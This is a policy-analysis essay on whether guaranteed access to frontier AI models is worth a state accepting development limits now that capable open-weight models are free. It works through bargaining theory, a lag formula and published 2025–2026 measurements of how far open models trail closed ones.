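# Open-weight AI models and the value of access bargains: what guaranteed access is worth when capable models are free

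## What an access bargain is and why free models trouble it

An access bargain is an agreement in which a state accepts limits on how it develops or uses artificial intelligence (AI) in exchange for AI benefits. The supplier is usually a government, or a group of governments, with leading AI companies under its jurisdiction. It offers a benefit guarantee, which is a promise to keep providing models, computing power, money or other help. Researchers have proposed several of these bargains since 2023, mainly to bring countries without leading AI companies into common safety rules. No general treaty of this kind is in force.

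The proposals assume that a state which stays outside the bargain will lack access to capable AI. That assumption is weaker now that several companies publish capable models that anyone may download and run. A government that can get much of the benefit for free has less reason to accept limits in exchange for it.

### The exchange in a simple case

Suppose a middle-income country has a national data centre, a few strong university groups and a plan to build its own large language model. In an agreement with an AI supplier, its government promises not to train any model above a set size and to let inspectors check the data centre. In return, the supplier promises the country's ministries, hospitals and companies access to the best models in existence, at a price they can afford. If the inspectors find a forbidden project, the supplier ends the service.

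Training creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a huge body of text and other data. Most proposals set the size limit in training compute, which is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that training takes. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

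The supplier's threat works only if the benefit is excludable, meaning that the supplier can withhold it from one state while giving it to others. Losing the benefit must also leave that state worse off. A government will compare what it gets by signing the agreement with its outside option, the best result it can get without signing. The smaller the difference, the less the supplier can ask for.

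### Who has proposed it

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) built the exchange around trade. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states whose regulators hold AI companies to agreed minimum standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips and models to those states. In the stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into law to earn its certificate, so non-members would be shut out by default. The limits on AI development are milder than in the simple case above, because a company could still build beyond a threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, if it had a licence. The main inducement is access to certified states' markets, though Trager and colleagues also wanted an international body to spread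 safe AI technologies and to monitor companies on behalf of states that cannot afford a full regulator.

A year later, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) explicitly proposed benefit sharing as compensation for the burdens of regulating AI and limiting its spread. The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Members would regulate frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date) within their own borders, share the benefits of the safe ones, and work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, support for domestic expertise, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier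 hardware and software.

O'Keefe acknowledged that, under his own design, a recipient given chips or the model itself could leave the agreement and keep them. He concluded that the benefits must be generous but also robust to a recipient's defection, and he left open how to achieve both.

Other versions rely more on hardware or less on formal obligation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the United States to support access to useful AI applications so that other countries would want less frontier computing capacity, which is roughly an access bargain without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the inducements proposed in the literature and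 thought benefit sharing and trade were the most promising.

### What a supplier can offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a research paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest account of the benefits an access bargain could offer. It sorts them into three kinds: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

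"Resources" means computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Computing power suits a bargain because a supplier that rents it out over the internet can increase or withdraw it at will. But the resources depend on one another, so computing power does little for a country without engineers to use it.

A supplier can provide access to a model through an application, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests to the model, or by publishing the model for anyone to download. Dennis and colleagues rightly count publication as a form of benefit sharing, but it is useless as an inducement because a supplier cannot make access conditional on one government's signature if anyone can download the model.

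Money is the most flexible, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on something else. The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to pledge in advance to give away part of their profits above some very high level. The record of foreign aid is a reason to be cautious about such promises. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income.

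States may share benefits for reasons unrelated to treaties, such as economic development or helping poorer countries build their own technology sectors. The access bargain falls under what Dennis and colleagues call geopolitical motivations. A state may gain by ignoring safety standards that every other state follows, but making benefits depend on compliance could change that.

### Weights, hosting and recall

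A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes them as "the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence", and anyone who has them has a working copy of the model. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights to itself and sells hosted access, which means customers use an app or an API to reach a model running on the company's servers or a partner's. The strongest frontier models are closed, and companies offer some of them only to selected users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Many writers call such models "open-source", although the developer often withholds the training data and some of the code.

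A state that relies on free models still has to pay for inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model for its users. This costs far less than training, and Trager and colleagues concluded that many more actors can run an advanced model than can create one. The difference in cost is less reassuring than it was in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers now get large gains on hard problems by letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps when it answers. A free model run on too little hardware will lose some of that performance.

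A host can end hosted access quickly by closing an account or blocking a country, but a developer cannot withdraw weights it has already published. Each download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer and, as Trager and colleagues point out, is small enough to move over the internet or on consumer storage devices. The developer can remove the original file or put a stricter licence on the next version, but people who already have copies can still run them and pass them on. Safeguards built into the model do not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can weaken them by fine-tuning (further training on new data) at a small fraction of the original training cost.

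Dennis and colleagues treat this permanence as a safety problem because a model that has spread widely is practically impossible to restrict or recall, even if someone discovers that it is dangerous. It looks more like an advantage to a government weighing an access bargain. The same researchers warn that a state could build its public services on hosted models and later face a supplier that threatens to cut off access unless the state changes an unrelated policy. A state running its own copy of an open-weight model does not face that threat.

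Downloading an open-weight model secures only one version of it. The file does not improve by itself, and the developer may never publish a successor. So the value of the free alternative depends partly on the lag, which is how long open-weight models take to reach a level of capability after a closed model does.

### The redundancy objection

Dennis and colleagues put redundancy first among the challenges to benefit sharing. If AI's benefits are large and spread quickly through ordinary markets, a programme to share them adds little. They noted that by about the start of 2025, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly available models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and prices for hosted access were falling fast. They added that most people will never need to build a model from scratch to benefit from one, and that most of the world could already use free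 models near the frontier.

They also gave reasons for doubt. A month of moderate use of one leading model through its API, with a million tokens (fragments of text) in and a million out, cost about $18, or roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection. Downloads are also a poor measure of benefit, since people may download a model and do nothing useful with it. Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries more than half the population uses AI, but that across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%.

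That last figure only partly supports benefit guarantees. Where people lack electricity, connections or skills, they would have the same trouble using a better hosted model as they have using a free download. The low figures therefore support a guarantee that pays for those things much more strongly than one that offers only models.

The objection also has different implications for bargaining than for aid. A donor that wants to promote development should welcome benefits that spread without its help, and it can spend the money elsewhere. But a supplier that offers those benefits in exchange for a signed agreement loses its leverage. One response is to make the benefit scarce again. Dennis and colleagues describe how leading states could place new controls on technology that would otherwise have reached poorer countries through trade, then offer to ease the controls in return for agreement.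 They present this as coercion, and a recipient government would probably see it that way too. States could at least attempt this with hosted services and chips, but not with model weights that are already on the recipient's own machines.

### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

Free models worried the designers of access bargains less when the companies able to make strong models were American. In July 2024, O'Keefe listed the leading frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and noted that all were US companies. Meta was already publishing its weights, but the US government could have tried to stop it through ordinary law.

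In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to o1, a closed model that OpenAI had released only months before, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's licence allowed commercial use. The company also published smaller models, some of which could run on a single ordinary computer. It made these by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. President Trump said the launch "should be a wake-up call" for the American AI industry, according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*.

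R1 mattered for access bargains because a Chinese company had published it. A US-led supplier could no longer assume that it and its allies controlled every source of strong models, so its promise of access had to compete with a product it could neither withdraw nor regulate. O'Keefe had expected competition from Chinese technological aid with fewer conditions. A downloadable model goes further than aid because the recipient doesn't have to negotiate with anyone.

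R1 did less to weaken the other half of O'Keefe's case, which concerned hardware. By his estimate, the United States and its democratic allies accounted for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and DeepSeek itself had trained on chips from the American company Nvidia. Unlike model weights, a chip can also be held by only one owner at a time. Nor could a single release show that open-weight models would stay close to the frontier in later years.

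### The question and the order of work

The question is how much a benefit guarantee is worth to a state that can download capable models for free, and whether that is enough to make up for the limits the state would accept in return. The answer will differ by state and by guarantee.

The assessment begins with how much a guarantee adds to a country's outside option, since the supplier should not be credited with the full value of AI to that country. This requires measuring how far free models lag behind the newest ones, then estimating what the lag costs a developing economy, where many useful tasks may not need the newest model. The assessment next covers the cost of the hardware, power and staff needed to run free models. It then turns to the rival offers: the terms on which the United States provides access, China's open-weight models, and the national language models that some countries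 build on open foundations.

We can compare the benefits with what a signatory gives up only after that. We then check whether governments and companies could agree to restrain open releases, which would make access scarcer and the guarantee more valuable. We also check how similar promises fared with earlier technologies. Finally, we choose the benefits that keep their value when the models are free.

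## Calculating what a guarantee of access adds

A state gains from signing an access bargain only if what it gets under the agreement, minus the cost of its obligations, is worth more than its outside option. Let A be the yearly value of AI to the country if it signs, C the yearly cost of what it promises, and O the yearly value of AI if it stays out. Signing pays when

A − C > O, which is the same as C < A − O.

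The guarantee adds A − O. A supplier can ask for no more than that, because a government that had to give up more would be better off refusing.

Suppose the best models would be worth $1 billion a year (an invented figure) to the middle-income country with the national data centre. If the country would have no AI at all without signing, it should accept obligations costing up to $1 billion a year. If free models would bring it $800 million a year anyway, it should accept obligations costing no more than $200 million a year, even though the supplier is providing exactly the same service.

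### How a better alternative weakens the supplier

How close the price comes to the ceiling depends on how the two sides bargain. If the supplier could make one final offer, the state would accept anything slightly better than its outside option, and the supplier would collect nearly the whole difference. In most negotiations both sides can make offers, and the result is harder to predict. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives the example of an academic negotiating her wage with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university must at least match that offer, but it is less obvious whether holding it gets her anything more.

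*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested two predictions about how outside options affect a bargain. Under the first, which economists had often assumed, each side receives what it could get elsewhere and the two then divide the rest. Under the second, an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would leave to take it. The results favoured the second prediction.

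Suppose the state and the supplier are equally strong bargainers, and each dollar of obligation is worth a dollar to the supplier. If the state's outside option is worth $300 million, the starting-point method gives the state $650 million of the $1 billion. The second method gives it only $500 million, because an even split is already better than leaving, so the state's threat to leave isn't credible. If the outside option is worth $800 million, the threat is credible, and the supplier can ask for no more than $200 million.

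Free models may strengthen the state further, because a ministry can use them while the talks go on. It therefore loses less from delay than the academic, whose rival offer pays her nothing until she moves. Muthoo's *Inside Options* (2009) deals with benefits of this kind, such as those a seller gets from a house until it is sold. In standard bargaining models, such a benefit does act as a starting point, so the state would keep $900 million and the supplier would get obligations worth $100 million.

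Development lending offers some evidence that governments bargain this way. *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2017) found that World Bank loans to 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 carried 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid, though later research has disputed the effect. *Can International Organizations Constrain States?* (Clark, 2022) found a similar pattern at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where countries that also belonged to a rival lender negotiated less demanding programmes. Clark argues that lenders can recover their leverage by agreeing on common terms, as the IMF and the European Union did in Greece and Ireland. This is easiest when the lenders' most powerful members are geopolitically aligned, so it would probably be harder for a supplier whose main competitor is China.

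### Why the supplier must be able to exclude

Any benefit a state would get whether or not it signed appears in both A and O, so it drops out of the calculation. Much of the safety an agreement creates is like this. If other countries' restraint makes a disaster less likely, a small country is safer even if it has promised nothing.

Climate treaties have the same weakness. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, lists the conditions for a successful club of states, including that each member gains even after paying its dues and that members can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves. Clean air fails the second condition. In his simplest model, with identical countries and no penalties, stable coalitions have only two or three members, however many countries there are. Nordhaus proposes a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, and his calculations suggest that a fairly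 low one would bring high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. The tariff works by making it less attractive to stay out of the club, as would the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI.

Hosted access does meet the condition, as the United States showed in June 2026. Anthropic had offered roughly 200 organisations a preview of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and had released a less powerful version more widely. The US Commerce Department then ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted partners", according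 to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

The episode also reduces the value of such a supplier's promise. If a state thinks there is an 80% chance that the supplier will keep its word, and would use free models if it didn't, the state should count only 80% of what the guarantee adds. Even 80% may be too high, since Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits could be more vulnerable after losing them than if it had never had them.

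A supplier must also be willing to use its power to exclude states that don't sign. Dennis and colleagues noted that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already on sale in most countries. As long as a state can buy the best models without signing, a guarantee adds only a lower price or a more secure supply. The calculation below therefore applies to a supplier that would deny non-signatories frontier models, leaving them with the free ones.

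### The lag formula

Suppose the best model is worth V a year to a country today, and that this value grows steadily at rate g. After t years the best model of the day will be worth V·e^(gt), where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose also that free models have a constant lag of L years. Today's free model is then as good as the best model was L years ago, so it is worth V·e^(−gL). Subtracting this from V gives what the guarantee adds:

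V − V·e^(−gL) = V × (1 − e^(−gL)).

The expression in brackets is the guarantee's share of the total value. If the value doubles every year, g is about 0.69. With a lag of four months, a free model has 79% of the best model's value, and the guarantee adds the other 21%. At seven months the guarantee adds 33%, and at ten months 44%.

| Growth in the best model's yearly value | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months | Lag of 16 months |
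|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 7% | 12% | 17% | 26% |
| Doubling each year | 21% | 33% | 44% | 60% |
| Quadrupling each year | 37% | 55% | 69% | 84% |

These percentages are only illustrative because the growth rates are invented. The two shorter lags, however, match the range that the UK's AI Security Institute gave for cyber capabilities in July 2026, as reported in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

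The share depends only on g multiplied by L, so a percentage error in growth affects it as much as the same percentage error in the lag. Growth is probably harder to estimate. Researchers can compare models on the same tests, but g is the growth in what a particular country gets out of them, which could be slow even while test scores rise quickly.

If the lag is constant, the share stays the same from year to year, but the dollar amount changes. In the $1 billion example with yearly doubling, a four-month lag makes the guarantee worth $206 million in the first year and $413 million in the next. If the state's obligations have a fixed cost, such as hosting inspectors, the bargain becomes better for the state each year, but it may not if the state has given up a domestic industry that would have grown just as fast. If the agreement halted frontier training while open developers continued, they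 would catch up after L years, and the guarantee of a better model would then add nothing.

### Insurance against an end to free releases

A constant lag requires open developers to keep publishing. They might stop, and CNAS has read draft Chinese export controls as a sign that Beijing could be turning away from open weights. Existing copies would still work, but the best closed models would move further ahead of them every month. If releases stopped today, the lag after t years would be L + t, and the guarantee's share would be

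1 − e^(−g(L + t)).

With yearly doubling and an initial lag of four months, the share is 21% on the day of the last release. A year later, the lag is sixteen months and the share is 60%.

A state should weight the two outcomes by their probabilities. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that releases are about to stop, it should expect the share in a year's time to be 0.9 × 21% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 25%. At a 30% chance, the expected share is 33%, the same as for a seven-month lag with no risk of a stop.

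The insurance matters more in a long agreement, and a one-year guarantee provides hardly any of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that releases stop for good. After five years, there is a 41% chance that they have stopped, and they may have stopped years earlier. The expected share in the fifth year, averaged over all possible stopping dates, is 45%, more than double the figure for a constant lag.

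There are two reasons to think the insurance figures are too high. First, engineers can keep improving an old model by fine-tuning it and building better software around it. Second, a state has other ways to get newer capabilities. Commey (2026) lists independent development, theft, leaks, distillation and access bought through intermediaries in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of when developers should hold models back. If open releases ended, the state would lose only one route, so its effective lag would probably grow by less than a month each month.

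The supplier may also become less reliable once free releases stop, because it will face less competition and have more to gain from demanding new concessions. A guarantee is useful insurance only if it fixes the price and conditions in advance, for long enough to cover an end to free releases.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats a slightly older model as slightly less valuable, which is wrong for tasks that only the best model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that both open and closed models could handle tasks of under eight hours, but only closed models could handle those of eight to twelve hours. Open models could do these longer tasks about four months later. Access to the best model therefore adds almost nothing for a ministry whose tasks all take under eight hours, but for an organisation that needs the longer tasks done, it adds their full value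 until a free model can do them.

Using a capability score in place of value can mislead, as Mozilla's figures also show. The length of task that closed models could handle was 1.74 times that of open models, and was doubling about every five and a half months. Using task length as the measure of value in the formula gives a share of 43%, which is too high for the ministry and too low for the organisation.

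Commey's approach suits these all-or-nothing cases better. It assumes that a user either has an adequate substitute for a capability or does not, and that the substitute arrives at a random time. If substitutes arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). For people who defend software against attack, Commey assumes a rate of 0.70, which means an average wait of 1.43 years and about a 50% chance of still waiting after one year. A government could replace this with its own rate, and should use a separate rate for each service it cares about, since a model good enough to find security flaws may be no substitute for one that can deploy the repairs.

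Competition is another problem for the formula because it can make a small lead worth far more than 21%. A software exporter may lose an entire contract to a firm whose model is four months newer. If both firms' governments sign the agreement, neither firm has the lead, so the competitive part of the benefit depends on who else has signed. Each new member makes it a little worse to be outside, which gives the supplier leverage that the formula leaves out.

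For a state racing to build the strongest AI, the outside option includes the chance of winning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) found that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still prefer an agreement, given plausible values for victory and for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning otherwise. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96 times as much as the agreement, so the leader should sign. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, racing is worth 1.28 times as much, and the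 leader should not sign unless the weaker side offers concessions. Access to models hardly affects this decision, so the lag formula doesn't help with it.

Finally, some users lack the hardware or staff to run the free model well, or at all. If a country can get only a fraction a of a free model's value, the guarantee's share becomes 1 − a·e^(−gL). With yearly doubling, getting half the value is equivalent to using a model a year older, so a four-month lag again gives 60% rather than 21%. This holds only if the hosted service doesn't have the same problem. Poor internet connections, for example, might halve the value of both models. The share would then stay at 21%, but the guarantee would be worth half as much.

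## Measuring the gap between free and frontier models

To use the lag formula, a state has to estimate L. Estimates published in 2026 range from about three to ten months. If the best model's value doubles every year, a guarantee would add 16% at the low end and 44% at the high end. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers tested and how they counted, so taking the midpoint is a poor way to choose.

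### How to compute a lag

One way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first did as well. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. K2.6 was therefore ahead of an eight-month-old closed model but still behind a five-month-old one.

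The relevant figure depends on the question. A government that wanted a free equivalent of GPT-5 might have waited eight months for it. To find out how out of date K2.6 is, the government would count from the last day on which no closed model was better, at least five months earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops.

The index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so Epoch fits a statistical model to the available scores to place all the AI models on a single scale.

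### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and measured the average horizontal distance between the two curves. Lags at particular capability levels differed greatly from that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

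Epoch's next estimate, in May 2026, was that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. This time, for each day, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

The average depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model had needed the higher score outright, the average would have been six months. Six months is the better figure for valuing a guarantee, because a state would be paying for the expected difference between two models, whether or not that difference is statistically significant.

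The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the two estimates use different methods and the earlier one's confidence interval includes four months.

Converting the score difference into time gives a different estimate. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months. The lenient rule for catching up explains much of the difference from the four-month estimate. The conversion is also rough, because it uses an average rate and the frontier rises in jumps. Among models without reasoning, progress was only 6 points a year, so the same gap would have been sixteen months. A score difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores were rising at the time.

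### Public tests and private tests

Epoch warned that its four-month estimate of the gap might be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

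One likely reason is that the questions and answers in a public test are on the internet and can leak into a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to a known test without copying its questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can easily raise a public score by building training exercises that closely mimic the benchmark. Closed developers can do this too, but the difference between public and private results suggests that open developers do it more.

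The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was within about two percentage points of the best closed model on each of three public mathematics tests. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models must rewrite working programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

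Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would put it at most two months behind the frontier. CAISI judged its overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The mathematics tests were too easy to separate strong models, several of which scored above 95%, while even the best scores on PortBench were well below the maximum. Some private tests may also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform slightly worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's reported scores on two tests. In the 17-benchmark comparison, some closed developers may have had some access to tests labelled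 private, which would also increase the measured lag.

I would still give private tests more weight than public ones, because no developer has practised on a ministry's own files.

### Later measurements, from Kimi K3 onwards

A model can have a long lag on one task and none on another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the result and noted that earlier estimates had put China six to twelve months behind.

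A week later, British and American government testers found a wide gap in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

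Cloutier and colleagues encountered a milder version of the same problem. K3 outscored Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Cyber tasks have the most detailed lag estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short, single-skill tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks, though AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. For most of 2025, AISI's estimate was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an October 2026 measurement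 of GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Because the tests differ, the two results don't show whether the gap widened again after July, but six months is a reasonable working figure.

Estimates of general capability vary more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the gap at four to eight months in December 2025, using other organisations' data. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On 1 September 2026, after the releases of K3 and GLM-5.3, Mozilla found a five-point gap on Epoch's index, or a little over four months at the usual rate of progress.

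The newest figures are from 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A government that would not run a Chinese model such as Kimi might therefore face almost twice the lag.

Researchers disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues found that in each new era of AI development, open models take about half as long to catch up as in the previous one. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current era. This pattern is based on three eras and depends on which model starts each one. In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

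A forecast from June 2026 shows the risk of extrapolating the lag between open and frontier models. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. He then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's best open model was still three months behind. A state would do better to assume a steady lag and test how much its decision changes if that assumption is wrong.

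### What holds the gap open and what closes it

Closed developers have more computing power. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released more than eight months later, was trained with about a seventh as much. The GPT-5 figure is speculative because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used.

But followers need much less compute than leaders. By the same estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, and it came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Some of that saving comes from more efficient training, and some from research that other developers have published. A follower also knows that a result is possible and can skip many of the experiments that the leader had to run.

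Unpublished methods give the leader a temporary advantage. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes a research advance and pulls ahead by releasing a model built on it. Its competitors then work out what it did. Skilled researchers both find new methods and reconstruct other people's. The leaders also release models more often, with OpenAI and Anthropic together averaging one every 51 days in the current era, compared with one every 120 days in the previous era.

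Distillation is a more direct way to catch up, since training on a stronger model's answers saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. It also always involves a delay, because a developer can't collect a model's answers before it has access to the model.

It is unclear how many months distillation takes off the lag. Cloutier and colleagues name it as one reason that methods don't stay secret, but give no figure. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so weak at cyber attacks. That would make sense if closed models refused to demonstrate such attacks, leaving few examples to copy. But a shortage of computing power for training on long tasks could produce the same weakness.

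GLM-5.3 doesn't settle the matter either. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to carry out tasks. The two releases were two months apart, so an open developer can evidently improve quickly without training a new model from scratch. Post-training often includes both distillation and practice on tasks that a computer can mark. To separate their effects, someone would have to train the same model with and without a closed model's answers. Without such a test, a state can't predict how much the lag would grow if closed developers managed to block distillation.

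Efficiency also reduces the size of the machine needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A school or clinic with one good desktop computer can therefore expect a lag of up to a year, even when a national data centre could run an open model only four months behind the frontier.

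### Which frontier to measure from

Most published estimates of the lag compare open models with the best closed models on public sale. Even these estimates can overstate how useful the closed models are to ordinary customers. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards that block some customer requests. A security team using the public versions might have some of its requests refused, while GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI tested its ability to write software attacks. A guarantee of ordinary commercial access would then add less than the test scores suggest.

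CAISI also tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected users could get, and its advantage over GLM-5.2 varied greatly by task:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Best public model tested | Mythos Preview (selected users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| Solving security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 78% | 80% |

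On the first test, access to Mythos Preview nearly doubled the lead over the free model, GLM-5.2. On the other two it made little or no difference, so a state that mainly wants better software shouldn't give up much for it. GLM-5.2's lag behind Mythos Preview on the first test was at least three months, with no known upper limit, because Mythos Preview was about three months old when CAISI published its results and GLM-5.2 was still far behind it.

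Developers also have finished models that they have not yet released. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If an open model is four months behind the public frontier, a 114-day delay would put it nearly eight months behind the best model inside a company. The true figure is somewhat lower, because open developers also take time to publish. This larger gap matters to a state worried about what the supplier's own government can do. It counts toward the value of a guarantee only if the supplier promises access before public release.

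### Choosing a lag for a particular use

A state can choose its figure for L in five steps.

1. **List the tasks, and what the supplier would provide for each.** A promise of ordinary commercial access calls for the lag behind public models, with their safeguards switched on. A promise of restricted models calls for a separate estimate on the tasks where those models are better.
2. **Identify the open model that the country would really use.** It may be smaller than the best one available, or come from a different country.
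3. **Test both models on the state's own work.** A few hundred real cases that have never been online, marked by people who don't know which model produced which answer, would be more informative than any public ranking. Older closed models should take the same test, if they are still available, so that the result can be converted into months.
4. **Where testing isn't possible, borrow an estimate from the most similar task.** The table below gives starting points. A lag from public tests should be a lower limit if the work is unlike anything in a published benchmark.
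5. **Average over time.** A measurement taken the day after a major release, open or closed, is a poor guide to a five-year agreement.

| Use | Starting figure for L | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| General office work on a full-size open model | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI, lenient and strict counts |
| Long or unfamiliar software projects | 6 to 10 months | CAISI's overall comparison and the private benchmarks |
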